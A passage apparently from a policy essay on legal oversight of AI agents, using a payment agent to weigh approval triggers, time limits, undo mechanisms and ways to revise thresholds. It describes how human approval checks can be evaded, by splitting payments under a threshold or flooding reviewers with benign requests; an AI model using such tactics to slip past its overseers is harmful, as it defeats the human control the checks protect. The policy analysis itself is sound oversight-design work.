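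If the property manager had to approve every payment, someone would spend five hours reviewing 600 requests at half a minute each, and would probably stop paying attention long before reaching the forged account. Microsoft argues that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. Suppose only payments above $25,000 or to an account changed in the past month needed approval, and 12 payments met either condition. The agent would set those aside and continue with the other 588. On Monday the accountant would telephone the roofing contractor on its old number, and the forger would receive nothing. The 12 checks would take two hours at ten minutes each.

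A limit triggered by actions deals with harm that happens all at once, which no practical review interval can prevent. It also lets harmless work continue all weekend. But it depends on the right choice of triggers, and people can change their conduct to avoid them. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and so many customers split their deposits to avoid the report that Congress made doing so a crime. A forger who knew about the $25,000 trigger could likewise send several smaller invoices, though the changed account would still require approval.

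Attackers could also exploit the approval process. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. For example, a forger could send 200 genuine-looking change-of-address requests before the one that mattered.

"Irreversible" needs a definition too. A deleted file can be recovered if there is a backup, and a bank transfer can be reversed while it is still queued. Google Cloud has called for "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that a person can reverse them together. The law could treat an action as irreversible unless the company had tested a way to undo it. Companies would then have a reason to build backups and delays, which would protect people even if no reviewer noticed a problem.

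Some harm comes from actions that would never trigger a review. If the agent misread a tax rule and overpaid 400 small invoices by $50 each, it would lose $20,000 by Sunday without making one unusual payment. A review required by a time limit could catch the error while the loss was still small. An action trigger therefore works better when combined with a time limit, and that limit can be longer than it would have to be without the trigger.

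### How to revise a number

Each of these forms, except an approval requirement with no monetary threshold, needs at least one number that can go out of date. The simplest safeguard is an expiry date. If an eight-hour limit lapsed after two years, legislators would have to re-examine the evidence before renewing it. But they might fail to agree. In 1994 the US Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years, and the ban expired in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. A law on agents could impose a duty of adequate oversight when the number lapses, so that a deadlock would not leave companies without any duty.

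Legislators can also let another body change the number. The AI Act empowers the Commission to amend the 10²⁵ threshold as training methods and hardware improve. The European Parliament or the member states' governments then have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. The Commission doesn't seem to have changed the figure yet. Delegation makes revision easier, but it makes the Commission the obvious target for lobbying, and the Commission may still not update the number in time.

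The law could instead link the number to a measurement, so that it changed automatically. The choice of measurement is critical. If the limit grew in proportion to METR's time horizons, eight hours would become about 80 within a year at the current pace, although a more capable agent is not necessarily a safer one. A link to actual risk would be better:

New limit = old limit × √(old risk ÷ new risk)

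Risk here is the hazard rate multiplied by the harm per hour, as in the formula for the best interval. If incidents fell from four in every thousand hours to one, an eight-hour limit would rise to sixteen hours. If agents then moved money four times as fast, the harm per hour would quadruple and the limit would return to eight hours.

Companies would supply most of the incident reports and would gain from leaving some out, so a regulator would need to check them with random audits. The regulator would also have to restrict how often the time limit could change. If the limit fell from sixteen hours to eight on a Friday afternoon, the property manager would have to find a reviewer for Saturday night. The regulator could publish each change three months ahead, unless a serious incident showed that the current limit was dangerous.
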